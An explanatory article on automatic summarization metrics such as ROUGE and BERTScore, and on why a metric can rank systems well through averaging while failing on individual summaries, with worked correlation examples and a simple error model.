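# Why automatic summary metrics can be valid for comparing systems yet fail on individual summaries

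## How summaries are scored by machine and by people

An automatic summarization system is a computer program that condenses one or more documents into a short text that keeps the main points. To tell whether a new system improves on older ones, researchers can ask people to judge the summaries or have another program, called an automatic metric, score them. Most metrics compare the system's summary with a reference summary that a person has written for the same document. The best known is ROUGE, a family of metrics that count the words or word sequences a summary shares with the reference.

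Defenders of ROUGE grant that shared words are a crude sign of quality. They hold that the errors on single summaries mostly cancel over many documents, so the systems with higher average scores are generally the ones people prefer. If so, a metric could be good at comparing systems but poor at comparing individual summaries. Testing this requires a set of summaries that both the metric and people have scored.

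### Why researchers want automatic scores

Judging summaries by hand takes time. Lin, the creator of ROUGE, estimated in *Looking for a Few Good Metrics* (2004) that even a simple manual evaluation at one annual contest would take more than 3,000 hours. Online crowd workers have made judging cheaper, but large evaluations still need a great many judgements. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020), Bhandari, Gour and colleagues paid such workers 15 to 20 US cents a summary and collected 10,000 judgements to compare 25 systems on 100 news articles. Covering all 11,490 articles in the test set the same way would take about 1.15 million judgements, and each new system would add more. The work is also mentally demanding, judges disagree, and for less-resourced languages they can be hard to recruit, as *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages*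 (2025) points out.

ROUGE runs on an ordinary computer and gives the same score every time. By 2010 it had in effect become the standard for summarization papers, according to *NLG Evaluation* (2026), and it still is. *References Matter* (2025) surveyed the summarization papers at three language-technology conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found ROUGE in 79% of them. BERTScore, the next most common metric that needs a reference summary, appeared in 44%. Both figures are slightly low because some of the surveyed papers don't evaluate any system.

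### How ROUGE works

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two summaries share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words. Three formulas turn the count into a score between 0 and 1:

- recall = shared n-grams ÷ n-grams in the reference summary
- precision = shared n-grams ÷ n-grams in the machine's summary
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

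Recall falls when the machine summary leaves out words that are in the reference, and precision falls when it adds words that aren't. F1 is high only when both recall and precision are high. Lin designed ROUGE as a recall measure (the "RO" stands for "recall-oriented"), though papers now commonly report F1. If a word or word pair is repeated, the number of matches counted is the smaller of its counts in the two texts.

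Suppose the reference summary is "the court upheld the ban on the drug" and a system writes "the court kept the ban on the drug". Both summaries have eight words, and seven of them match (counting "the" three times), so ROUGE-1 is 7/8, or 0.875. ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighbouring words. The reference has seven pairs, and two of them, "court upheld" and "upheld the", are missing from the system's summary, so ROUGE-2 is 5/7, or about 0.71.

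Precision, recall and F1 are equal here because the two texts are the same length. They differ when the summary is shorter. "The court upheld the ban" has five words, all of them in the reference, so its ROUGE-1 precision is 5/5, but its recall is 5/8 and its F1 is 0.77.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In the example of the court and the drug, this is "the court … the ban on the drug", so ROUGE-L is 7/8, the same as ROUGE-1. The two scores can differ when the word order changes. If a system writes "the ban on the drug the court upheld", every word matches and ROUGE-1 is 8/8. ROUGE-2 is 6/7 because one pair doesn't match, and ROUGE-L is 5/8 because the longest shared series is "the ban on the drug".

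Some documents come with several reference summaries, because two people rarely summarize a text in the same words. The software compares the machine's summary with each one and usually keeps the highest score or the average.

### Scoring similar words as well as identical ones

ROUGE gave "kept" no credit, although in that sentence it means much the same as "upheld". BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) proposed in *BERTScore* for machine-generated text in general, does not require exact matches, so "kept" would earn partial credit. A language model called BERT converts every word of both texts into an embedding, a long list of numbers that depends on the word and the sentence around it. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is close to 1 when the embeddings point in nearly the same direction. To get recall, BERTScore pairs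 each word of the reference with the most similar word in the machine's text and averages the similarities. To get precision, it pairs each word of the machine's text with the most similar word in the reference and averages again. F1 combines the two as before.

Zhang and colleagues give an example where word overlap is misleading. The reference is "people like foreign cars", and the two candidates are "consumers prefer imported cars", which means the same thing, and "people like visiting places abroad", which does not. BLEU and METEOR, two older overlap metrics from machine translation, score the sentence about travel higher. So does ROUGE-1, with a recall of 2/4 for that sentence and 1/4 for the correct paraphrase.

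The original tests of BERTScore used translations and image captions, so they did not show how well it works on summaries. Its raw values fall in a narrow part of the scale, so a single score is hard to interpret by itself, and the difference between two scores is more informative. More recently, researchers have begun prompting large language models, called LLM judges, to rate or compare summaries, often without a reference summary.

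### How people judge summaries

In one common method, a judge rates a summary from 1 to 5. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected such ratings on four qualities, and later work often borrows its definitions. Relevance is the selection of important content from the document. Consistency is factual agreement with the document, so an invented detail lowers it even if the detail is true. Fluency is the quality of the individual sentences, and coherence is how well they form an organized whole.

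A single summary can score very differently on different qualities. In the SummEval data, one system's summary about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover got the facts right but repeated the word "camera" three times at the end. Three experts gave it an average of 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency. Five crowd workers, with the same instructions, gave it 3.2 and 2.8.

That gap was typical. When Fabbri and colleagues averaged each group's scores and compared them over all the summaries, the correlation between experts and crowd workers was close to zero. The experts also agreed with one another less than the crowd workers did at first, reaching 0.41 against 0.49 on a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They reached 0.71 after a second round, in which they reviewed the scores that were far apart and could see what the others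 had given. Some of that gain may be conformity, a risk that Fabbri and colleagues acknowledged. They tested their metrics against the expert ratings only. Because expert and crowd ratings can differ this much, a claim that a metric agrees with "human judgement" needs to specify who gave the ratings.

The Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in 2004, depends less on the judge's taste. Annotators break the reference summaries into short statements of fact, called content units, and weight each unit by the number of references that contain it. A judge then marks which units the machine's summary expresses. *Overview of the TAC 2008 Update Summarization Task* (Dang and Owczarzak, 2009) gives an example with four reference summaries about a Russian submarine rescue. All four mention that a mini-submarine was trapped underwater, so that unit weighs 4. Only one mentions that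 it happened in eastern Russia, and only one mentions that the United States sent equipment, so those units weigh 1 each. A machine summary that expresses only these three facts earns 6 points. The references contain eight units on average, and the eight heaviest units add up to 18 points, so the score is 6/18, or 0.33.

With a single reference, there is nothing to weight the facts by, so the method becomes a checklist. Bhandari and colleagues wrote out up to 16 short facts from each reference summary and had four crowd workers mark each one as present or absent in a system's summary. The reference for a report on a football match between Bayern Munich and Porto yielded 13 facts. The workers found seven of them in the summary by BART, one of the systems under test, including the score and Thomas Müller's 27th Champions League goal. They did not find the aggregate result or the megaphone Müller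 used to lead the celebrations. BART's summary therefore covers 7/13 of the facts, or 0.54.

A Pyramid score measures only how much of the content chosen by the reference writers appears in a summary. Clumsy grammar does not lower the score if the judge can still recover the facts, and adding a false statement does not lower it either. The score is closest to a rating of relevance and reflects little of a summary's fluency or coherence.

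### The datasets on which researchers test metrics

To test a metric, researchers need summaries that people have already judged, most of which come from four collections. The oldest is from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a yearly contest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran from 2001. NIST's assessors wrote two to four reference summaries for each document or group of documents. They went through a reference piece by piece and marked how much of each piece a system's summary covered. Sometimes several systems produced identical text, and the assessors unknowingly judged it more than once. Lin reports that they gave the same mark about 82% of the time on single-document summaries and about 92% on summaries of several documents.

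In 2008 the contest continued under a new name, the Text Analysis Conference (TAC). That year's task had 48 topics. For each topic, the systems wrote a 100-word summary of ten news articles and another of ten later articles, and NIST supplied four reference summaries for each set of articles. Research teams submitted 71 runs, each a system's complete set of summaries. All were scored with ROUGE, and assessors judged 57 by hand, using Pyramid scores and 1-to-5 ratings for readability and for "responsiveness", or how well the summary met the stated need for information. Dang and Owczarzak report that the best system averaged 2.67 for responsiveness, while the human summary writers averaged 4.62.

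The two newer collections both draw on CNN/DailyMail, a large set of news articles that uses each story's bullet-point highlights as its reference summary. SummEval, by Fabbri and colleagues, covers 16 systems from 2017 to 2019 on 100 randomly chosen articles. Each article has eleven reference summaries: the original highlights and ten written by crowd workers. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every system summary on the four qualities. The collection is still in regular use, and *LLM-ReSum* (2026) tested 14 metrics on seven datasets, including SummEval.

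REALSumm, the collection by Bhandari and colleagues, contains checklist judgements of the kind shown in the Bayern Munich example. It covers 25 systems, 11 of them extractive (they copy sentences from the document) and 14 abstractive (they write new ones). Bhandari and colleagues sorted the test set by how well systems scored on each article, then sampled 100 articles evenly across that range to include both easy and hard ones.

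All four collections have the same shape. Picture a table with a row for each system and a column for each document. (In TAC a column stands for a set of ten articles.) Each cell holds one summary, and each summary has a metric score, x, and a human score, y:

| | Document 1 | Document 2 | … | Document 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | x, y | x, y | … | x, y |
| System B | x, y | x, y | … | x, y |
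| System C | x, y | x, y | … | x, y |

SummEval fills 1,600 such cells and REALSumm 2,500. The metric's scores and the human scores can be treated as two tables of the same size. Averaging along a row gives a system's overall score, which researchers report when they announce an improvement. A column contains the scores of different systems' summaries of one document, which matter to someone choosing the best of several summaries of the same article. The two tables can agree on the row averages and still disagree within the columns.

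## Agreement across systems and agreement on single summaries

A correlation coefficient expresses the agreement between two lists of scores as one number between −1 and 1. Three are in common use. Pearson's r measures how close the points lie to a straight line when one list is plotted against the other. Spearman's rho does the same with ranks in place of scores. Kendall's tau compares items two at a time. A pair counts as +1 if the metric and the human judges rank it the same way and −1 if they rank it oppositely, and tau is the average over all pairs, leaving ties aside. Tau is the easiest to interpret because the share of pairs on which the metric and the judges disagree is (1 − tau) ÷ 2. A tau of 0.6 means that they disagree on one pair in five.

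All three coefficients are computed from two lists of numbers, but a test collection provides two tables. Researchers turn the tables into lists in several ways, and the same metric can look excellent or useless depending on the method.

### Three ways of grouping the scores

Suppose a collection has n systems and m documents. Let xᵢⱼ be the metric's score for system i's summary of document j, and let yᵢⱼ be the human score for the same summary. With "corr" standing for any of the three coefficients, the definitions are:

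- system-level correlation = corr of the n pairs (x̄ᵢ, ȳᵢ), where x̄ᵢ is the average of xᵢ₁, …, xᵢₘ and ȳᵢ is the average of yᵢ₁, …, yᵢₘ
- summary-level correlation = (c₁ + … + cₘ) ÷ m, where cⱼ = corr of the n pairs (xᵢⱼ, yᵢⱼ) for document j
- pooled correlation = corr of all n × m pairs (xᵢⱼ, yᵢⱼ)

SummEval has 16 systems and 100 documents, so its system-level correlation is a single correlation over 16 points. The summary-level correlation is the average of 100 correlations, each over 16 points, and the pooled correlation is a single correlation over 1,600 points. Averaging correlations is standard practice, although the result is not strictly a correlation, as Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) point out in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*.

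A metric needs a high system-level correlation to choose between systems and a high summary-level correlation to choose between summaries of the same article. Some summarization systems also depend on summary-level agreement, because they use the scores of individual summaries to choose between candidates or learn from them.

Pooled correlation matters to a publisher who wants to hold back summaries that score below the same threshold for every document. A score of 35 then has to indicate roughly the same quality for a football report as for a court case. The other two correlations don't measure this, because both compare systems on the same documents.

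### A worked example

Take three systems, A, B and C, and three documents. People rate A's summary at 2, B's at 3 and C's at 4 on every document. A metric that runs from 0 to 100 gives these invented scores:

| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Metric average | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 42 | 18 | 30 | 30 | 2 |
| System B | 35 | 47 | 23 | 35 | 3 |
| System C | 28 | 40 | 52 | 40 | 4 |
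| Kendall's tau | −1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | |

The metric averages of 30, 35 and 40 put the systems in the same order as the human averages, so the system-level tau is 1, the highest possible value. On document 1, however, the worst summary scores highest and the best scores lowest, so all three pairs are in the wrong order and tau is −1. On document 2, the metric wrongly places B above C but orders the other two pairs correctly, so tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 1/3. On document 3, it wrongly places only A above B, so tau is again 1/3. The summary-level tau is the mean of −1, 1/3 and 1/3, which is −0.11. Someone who used this metric to choose between two summaries of the same document would pick the better one slightly less often than by tossing a coin.

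The two results are compatible because each system's scores differ from its average by +12, −12 and 0, in a different order for each system. These errors are large enough to reverse the ranking on a single document, but they cancel in the averages. In this example they cancel exactly, while real errors cancel only roughly, and only over many documents.

The pooled tau falls between the other two. The nine summaries form 27 pairs with different human ratings, and the metric orders 18 of them correctly and 9 wrongly, so the pooled tau is (18 − 9)/27, or 0.33. Most of the correctly ordered pairs compare summaries of different documents, and within documents the metric orders only four of nine pairs correctly.

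Now suppose that the reference summary for document 1 borrows many phrases from the article, so every system's score on that document rises by 30 points. The order within each document and the order of the averages stay the same, so the system-level tau is still 1 and the summary-level tau is still −0.11. The pooled tau drops to 0.19, because A's poor summary of document 1, now at 72, outscores every other summary in the table. If people had also preferred the summaries of document 1, the shift could have raised the pooled tau instead. Pooled correlation therefore mixes agreement about which summaries are better with agreement about which documents the systems handled well.

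### One name for different figures

The names above are not universal, and "summary-level" is the least consistently used. Besides Deutsch and colleagues, five recent papers show how much usage varies. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton, 2025) tests a way of using a language model as a judge. *CHI* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026) proposes a metric for invented facts. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) is about filling gaps in stories. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (Wang and Di, 2026) studies translations from a classic Chinese novel. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares the correlations themselves.

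| Paper | Average of one correlation per document | One correlation over all summaries | One correlation per system, across documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsch and colleagues | summary-level | | |
| Bhandari and colleagues | summary-level | | |
| Lawrence and colleagues | sample-level | summary-level | |
| Katwe and colleagues | | summary-level | |
| *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* | sample-level | | |
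| Gao and colleagues | input level | global level | item level |
| Wang and Di | | | sample-level |

The last column holds a fourth grouping, which holds the system fixed and measures whether the metric separates that system's good outputs from its bad ones. Gao and colleagues average the result over systems, whereas Wang and Di report it for each system separately. Only "system-level" has the same meaning in all seven papers.

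Two correlations in the same table of results can also differ in more than how the summaries are grouped. Katwe and colleagues report that their metric, CHI, reaches a Spearman correlation of 0.66 by system on SummEval but only 0.08 pooled. The 0.66 is agreement with the average of all four human ratings, while the 0.08 is agreement with the consistency rating alone. Against consistency, CHI's system-level correlation is 0.25. Much of the gap between 0.66 and 0.08 therefore comes from the change in human rating rather than the move from systems to summaries.

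The same correction affects Katwe and colleagues' advice. They recommend CHI for ranking systems and MiniCheck for flagging single summaries. MiniCheck, a model that checks whether the document supports each sentence of a summary, is ahead of CHI on consistency in both uses, with 0.35 against 0.25 by system and 0.38 against 0.08 pooled. CHI's lead in ranking systems comes from the other qualities, mainly relevance. The pooled figures are also limited because 82% of the summaries received the top mark for consistency, which leaves little variation for any metric to match.

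### How well ROUGE ranks systems

The best early case for using ROUGE to compare systems is *An Assessment of the Accuracy of Automatic Evaluation in Summarization*, by Owczarzak, Conroy and colleagues (2012). They used TAC data from 2008 to 2011, with 43 to 58 systems and 44 to 48 topics a year. They calculated the percentage of system pairs for which ROUGE and the human scores put the same system ahead. They preferred this percentage to a correlation because it shows directly how often a researcher relying on the metric will draw the wrong conclusion.

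The best variant for comparing systems was ROUGE-2 recall with stemming, which reduces words to their stems so that "cancel" matches "cancelled". It agreed with the Pyramid scores on 89% of pairs and with the responsiveness ratings on 83%. Leaving ties aside, those percentages correspond to a tau of 0.78 and 0.66. Agreement with Pyramid should be higher because Pyramid and ROUGE both compare a summary with the same references, while the assessors who rated responsiveness saw no references.

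Owczarzak and colleagues then tested whether ROUGE-2 found the same statistically significant differences between systems as the Pyramid and responsiveness scores. They compared each pair of systems topic by topic, because some topics are harder to summarize than others, and used a rank-based test. ROUGE-2 agreed with the Pyramid scores on whether two systems differed significantly for 81% of pairs, and with responsiveness for 75%. In less than half a percent of comparisons, both found a significant difference but in opposite directions. ROUGE-2 detected 91% of the differences that were significant by Pyramid score, but it also found a significant difference in about a third of the pairs that did not differ significantly by Pyramid score.

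These good results depend on a favourable mix of systems. Owczarzak and colleagues note that some systems were very good and others bad, which makes ranking easier. When two systems' ROUGE-2 scores differed by less than 0.013, the metric ranked the wrong one higher about half the time, but it always agreed with the human scores on which system was better if the gap was above 0.04.

Graham (2015), in *Re-evaluating Automatic Summarization with BLEU and 192 Shades of ROUGE*, objected that the study had covered only six variants of ROUGE. ROUGE has eight ways of counting matches, can be run with or without stemming and with or without common words such as "the", reports three scores (precision, recall and F1), and combines a system's scores by mean or median, which gives 8 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 192 versions. Graham tested all of them on the DUC data from 2004, using the average of content coverage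 and linguistic quality as the human score. The system-level Pearson correlations ran from 0.293 to 0.786, and the version that Owczarzak and colleagues had recommended scored 0.707. BLEU, a machine translation metric, reached 0.797. A claim that ROUGE ranks systems as people do is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the version, and a paper that reports "ROUGE-2" may not identify it.

### How certain the figures are

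On SummEval, Deutsch and colleagues found that ROUGE-1's Pearson correlation with the relevance ratings was about 0.6 at the system level and about 0.3 at the summary level. This matches the pattern that ROUGE's defenders describe. Deutsch and colleagues were mainly concerned with how much these correlations would change with different systems and documents, since people mostly apply a metric to systems and documents outside the test.

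They answered this with bootstrapping. They drew 16 systems at random from the 16, with replacement, so some systems appeared more than once and others not at all. They drew 100 documents from the 100 in the same way. The scores for the drawn systems on the drawn documents made up a new pair of tables, from which they recalculated the correlation. They repeated this many times and took the range holding the middle 95% of the correlations as the confidence interval.

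Redrawing only the documents while keeping the 16 systems fixed gives an interval that applies only to those 16 systems. To see whether this matters, Deutsch and colleagues split both the systems and the documents into random halves 1,000 times. Each time, they calculated a 95% interval for one metric, QAEval, on one half and checked whether it contained the correlation on the other half. A sound 95% interval should do so about 95% of the time. At the system level on SummEval, the intervals from redrawing only documents did so 70% of the time, those from redrawing only systems 81%, and those from redrawing both 98%. On REALSumm the figures were 68%, 80% and 94%. On the TAC data from 2008, even redrawing both gave 82%. Since redrawing only the documents did worst, the choice of systems evidently causes more of the uncertainty than the choice of documents.

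When both systems and documents are redrawn, the interval for ROUGE-2's system-level tau on SummEval runs from −0.09 to 0.84. Deutsch and colleagues calculate that a metric in this range would rank between 9% and 54% of system pairs wrongly. At the lower end, ROUGE-2 would be no better than guessing, and at the upper end it would be an excellent substitute for human judges. They doubt that the true value lies near either end, because most of the redrawn tables gave values closer to the middle. Still, 16 systems and 100 documents with expert ratings are too few to show whether ROUGE-2 ranks systems well or only moderately well.

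For the 2008 TAC data, with 58 systems, the interval is 0.49 to 0.74, so ROUGE-2 gets between 13% and 26% of pairs wrong. This fits the agreement with responsiveness that Owczarzak and colleagues measured. The intervals are higher and narrower on REALSumm than on SummEval. Deutsch and colleagues suspect that REALSumm's deliberate mix of easy and hard articles makes its summaries easier to tell apart. They consider SummEval's plain random sample closer to what a user would see in practice.

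Confidence intervals are much narrower for summary-level correlations than for system-level ones. A summary-level correlation averages over 100 documents, whereas a system-level correlation is computed from only 16 systems, so one unusual system can shift it. ROUGE's system-level correlation is higher than its summary-level correlation, but it is also less certain.

The problem becomes extreme with fewer systems. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (Kulkarni, Yari et al., 2025) compared 29 metrics with native speakers' ratings in six Indian languages. Most of the metrics had a system-level tau of 1.00, while ROUGE had 0.33 on summarization. But each task had only three systems, which form three pairs, so tau could only be −1, −0.33, 0.33 or 1. A metric that ordered the systems at random would have a one in six chance of scoring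 1, and ROUGE's 0.33 means that it put one pair in the wrong order. Neither result is much evidence of how the metrics would rank a fourth system.

Averaging does not guarantee good agreement across systems either. In Wang and Di's translation study, eight language models translated 500 passages from Chinese into Japanese, and 16 evaluators, half of them Chinese and half Japanese, shared the judging. Across the eight models, a learned metric and two LLM judges reached a tau of only 0.21 to 0.36 with the human ranking, and BLEU stayed below 0.1. Agreement was even weaker among passages translated by the same model. Averaging therefore helped, as expected, but even the best metric put about a third of the system pairs in the wrong order.

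### When single summaries are the easier case

Many people in the field assume that metrics agree better with human judges about systems than about individual summaries. Bhandari and colleagues tested this with eight metrics on REALSumm and on the TAC data from 2008 and 2009, and found it consistently true only on the 2008 data. For the 11 extractive systems in REALSumm, most metrics did better on summaries than on systems. The most extreme example was MoverScore. Like BERTScore, it compares word embeddings, but it measures how far the words of one text would have to move to match those of the other. Its Pearson correlation with the human scores was 0.05 by system and 0.74 by summary. For the 14 abstractive systems, some metrics did better on systems and others on summaries.

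Such a reversal is easy to produce with made-up numbers. Suppose people prefer system Q's summary to system P's on each of three documents, and a metric gives (P, Q) the scores (30, 32), (30, 32) and (40, 30). The metric picks the better summary on the first two documents, so the average summary-level tau is 1/3. But its large error on the third document raises P's average to 33.3, above Q's 31.3, so the system-level tau is −1.

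A likely reason in REALSumm is that the extractive systems were all strong and copied sentences from the same articles, so their averages were close together. A small error in a metric's average can then change their ranking. The differences on any one article are larger, because one system picks the sentences that contain the key facts and another misses them, and a metric can detect that. Agreement with the human scores is also easier because REALSumm's checklists come from the same reference summaries that the metrics use.

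The correlation of 0.05 is a rough figure because it comes from only 11 systems. The standard formula for the uncertainty of a Pearson correlation gives a range from about −0.57 to 0.63, and Deutsch and colleagues found that such ranges are too narrow for system-level correlations. MoverScore may therefore rank extractive systems moderately well, or rank them backwards. The result is poor evidence that MoverScore is useless for comparing extractive systems, but it does refute the assumption that a metric that agrees with human judgments on individual summaries will also agree with them on systems. Users have to check a metric at the level they care about, on the kind of system they are evaluating.

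A metric's success on single summaries also does not carry over from one collection to another. MoverScore was among the best metrics on the TAC data but fell well behind ROUGE-2 on REALSumm. BERTScore, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L had negative summary-level correlations on the 2009 TAC data, so for a typical topic they tended to give worse summaries higher scores, but all three did moderately well on other collections.

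### Which correlation tells metrics apart

The choice of grouping also matters when researchers use these correlations to decide which of two metrics is better. Deutsch and colleagues showed that a system-level comparison can reveal little. They made a copy of ROUGE-1 that scored only a random portion of each summary's words, then checked whether standard statistical tests would detect that the original was better. At the system level on SummEval, two commonly used tests almost never did, however many words the copy ignored. A third, the permutation test, was more sensitive. It repeatedly swaps the two metrics' scores for randomly chosen summaries and counts how often this produces a gap between their correlations larger than the real one. If it rarely does, the real gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

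Gao and colleagues extended the question to all the common correlations. They combined four groupings (system, input, item and global) with three coefficients (Pearson, Spearman and Kendall) to get 12 measures, and used these to evaluate 32 metrics. Fourteen were conventional metrics such as ROUGE and BERTScore, and 18 were LLM judges based on three OpenAI models in various setups. The test data came from six collections, of which only SummEval consists of summaries; the others cover translation, stories, dialogue and descriptions of data. On SummEval, each of the 12 measures produced a different ranking of the metrics, and changing the grouping altered the ranking more than changing the coefficient did.

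To compare the measures they used the permutation test on every pair of metrics and averaged the resulting p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing so large a gap by luck alone, so a low average means that the measure separates metrics well. They also split the documents into random halves 1,000 times, ranked the 32 metrics on each half, and calculated the tau between the two rankings. A measure that gives stable answers should have a high tau. Four of the 12 measures show the spread:

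| Measure | Average p-value (lower is better) | Tau between halves (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, Pearson | 0.107 | 0.774 |
| Summary-level, Pearson | 0.128 | 0.768 |
| System-level, Pearson | 0.136 | 0.698 |
| System-level, Kendall | 0.381 | 0.486 |

Pooled Pearson came first on both counts. The system-level measures came last on both with Spearman or Kendall, but did considerably better with Pearson's r. This makes sense because a pooled correlation on SummEval uses 1,600 points, while a system-level Kendall's tau uses 120 pairs of systems, many of which all the decent metrics order the same way.

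Gao and colleagues conclude that pooled Pearson is best for evaluating metrics, and it was best at the two things they tested, separating metrics and giving repeatable answers. But this is of little use for choosing between systems. As the worked example showed, pooled agreement depends partly on differences between documents, which have no bearing on which system is better. A developer choosing between systems still needs the system-level figure and has to either accept that it is uncertain or collect human scores for more systems. Someone choosing between summaries of one document can use the summary-level Pearson correlation with almost no loss, since it came close to the pooled one on both tests.

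In a last experiment, Gao and colleagues tested how the fineness of a metric's scores affects its agreement with people. LLM judges often give whole-number marks from 1 to 5, so many summaries tie. To get finer scores, the researchers had judges rate each text up to ten times and averaged the marks. They expected agreement with people to rise as the scores became as fine as the human ones, and it did for the pooled and summary-level measures with Pearson or Spearman. The system-level measures hardly changed. This is to be expected, since an average over 100 documents is already finely graded even if each mark is a whole number, though Gao and colleagues count it as a weakness. Rating every summary ten times would therefore mostly waste money when comparing systems, but it may be worth paying for when comparing single summaries.

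## Why averaging over documents can make a weak metric useful

In the worked example with systems A, B and C, the metric ranked the systems perfectly because its errors cancelled. In real data, errors cancel only under certain conditions, so the case for using ROUGE to compare systems depends on whether those conditions hold.

### The argument and its premises

Papineni and colleagues made this argument before ROUGE existed, in *BLEU* (2002), the paper that introduced the translation metric of that name. They imagine a system that writes "East Asian economy" where every reference translation has "economy of East Asia". The phrase is good English, but BLEU penalizes it heavily because few of its word sequences match. Papineni and colleagues accept such errors because BLEU only has to match human judgement on average over a test corpus, where, as they put it, "quantity leads to quality". They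 expect the errors to cancel when researchers compare systems, because BLEU treats all systems alike and the references come from several translators with different styles.

For summaries, the argument has four premises:

- The metric carries some signal, so better summaries tend to get higher scores, if only slightly.
- Its errors are largely independent from one document to the next.
- It does not consistently favour any system.
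- The systems really differ in quality.

If all four hold, adding documents reduces the error in each system's average score without shrinking the differences between systems. With enough documents, the averages fall into the right order.

### A model of metric error

A simple model shows what happens when a premise holds only partly. It splits each score into four parts:

metric score = system quality + this summary's deviation + system bias + noise

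System quality is the average human score a system would earn over an unlimited supply of documents. The deviation is how much better or worse one summary is than that average, and the summary's true quality is the sum of the two. System bias is the error the metric makes on every summary by one system, for instance because the system paraphrases more than the reference writers do. Noise is the rest of the metric's error, which changes from summary to summary.

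Let Q, u, b and e be the standard deviations of the four parts, in that order. Q is large when the systems differ a lot, and b is large when the metric favours some systems and penalizes others. We assume the parts are unrelated, so their variances (the squared standard deviations) add. The model has no term for anything that raises every system's score on a document by the same amount, because this does not affect comparisons on the same documents.

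Now average the metric's scores over M documents. Quality and bias are the same on every document, so averaging leaves them alone. The variance of the other two parts falls to (u² + e²)/M. The only part that the metric average shares with true system quality is quality itself, with variance Q². A correlation is the shared variance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which gives:

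system-level correlation with true quality = Q² ÷ (Q × √(Q² + b² + (u² + e²)/M)) = Q / √(Q² + b² + (u² + e²)/M)

On a single document, the metric score and the summary's true quality share both quality and deviation, with variance Q² + u². The same division gives:

summary-level correlation = √((Q² + u²) / (Q² + u² + b² + e²))

M appears only in the system-level formula, where it divides the noise but not the bias. As M grows, the correlation approaches Q / √(Q² + b²), and adding documents cannot raise this limit.

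Expressing a metric's scores in units of quality assumes that the metric carries some signal. Suppose its score rises by only a tenth of a point for each point of quality. Multiplying the scores by ten puts them on the quality scale without changing any correlation, but it also makes the bias and noise ten times larger. A weak signal therefore appears in the model as large values of b and e. If the signal is zero, no multiplier works, and averaging cannot reveal differences in quality.

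### Three illustrative cases

The values below are made up to show how the formulas behave.

| | Q | u | b | e | Summary level | System level, 100 documents | System-level limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy metric, varied systems | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Same metric, similar systems | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Steadier metric, nearly equal systems | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

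In the first case, the noise is four times as large as the differences between systems, so the metric is unreliable on single summaries. Averaging over 100 documents cuts the noise from 4 to 0.4, which makes the metric reliable for comparing systems. ROUGE's defenders have this situation in mind.

The second case uses the same metric and the same documents, but the systems are only a fifth as far apart. The bias of 0.3, which was small relative to a Q of 1, is large relative to a Q of 0.2. The correlation is 0.37 with 100 documents and would be 0.55 with all 11,490 articles in the CNN/DailyMail test set. That is already the limit, so adding more documents would not raise it further.

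In the third case, the metric does better on single summaries than it ever could on systems. By the formulas, this happens whenever u/e is larger than Q/b, meaning that the differences between summaries are larger relative to the noise than the differences between systems are relative to the bias. Here u/e is 0.67 and Q/b is 0.33. This may be why most metrics did better on summaries than on systems for REALSumm's extractive systems.

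Published system-level correlations are slightly higher than these formulas give. Researchers average the metric and human scores over the same documents, so the choice of documents affects both averages. For the third case at 100 documents, this raises the correlation from 0.27 to 0.39, still well below 0.55.

### Signal and real differences between systems

ROUGE usually carries some signal. On SummEval, ROUGE-1's summary-level correlation with the relevance ratings was about 0.3, close to the first case in the table. But the negative summary-level correlations on the 2009 TAC data show that a signal is not guaranteed.

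How much the systems differ depends on which ones researchers choose to compare. Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on three commercial translation programs and two human translators, one of whom was not a native speaker of either language. The programs scored 0.05, 0.08 and 0.09, and the people scored 0.19 and 0.26. BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.99 for monolingual judges and 0.96 for bilingual judges. A crude metric is enough when the gaps are this wide, and with only five data points, many metrics that separate people from machines would correlate highly with the ratings.

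Researchers usually compare a new summarization system with close rivals. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) estimated ROUGE's correlation with human judgement using only pairs of systems with the small score gaps common in practice, and its best estimate was near 0. The model predicts this kind of drop when Q is small.

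### How many documents and references ROUGE needs

Averaging reduces noise at the full rate only if the metric's errors on different documents are independent. Suppose the 100 documents in the first case are really four articles on each of 25 news events, and the metric makes the same error on all four. Averaging then reduces the noise only as much as 25 independent documents would, and the system-level correlation is 0.76 instead of 0.89. Any noise common to all of a system's summaries never averages out. If 1% of the noise variance is system bias of this kind, the limit on the correlation falls from 0.96 to 0.89.

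References can introduce errors that are shared across texts. Papineni and colleagues kept one randomly chosen reference translation out of four for each of 40 stories, and the ranking of the five systems did not change. They concluded that a large corpus with a single reference per text would be enough, as long as the references do not all come from the same translator. One translator's habits would favour the same system on every text.

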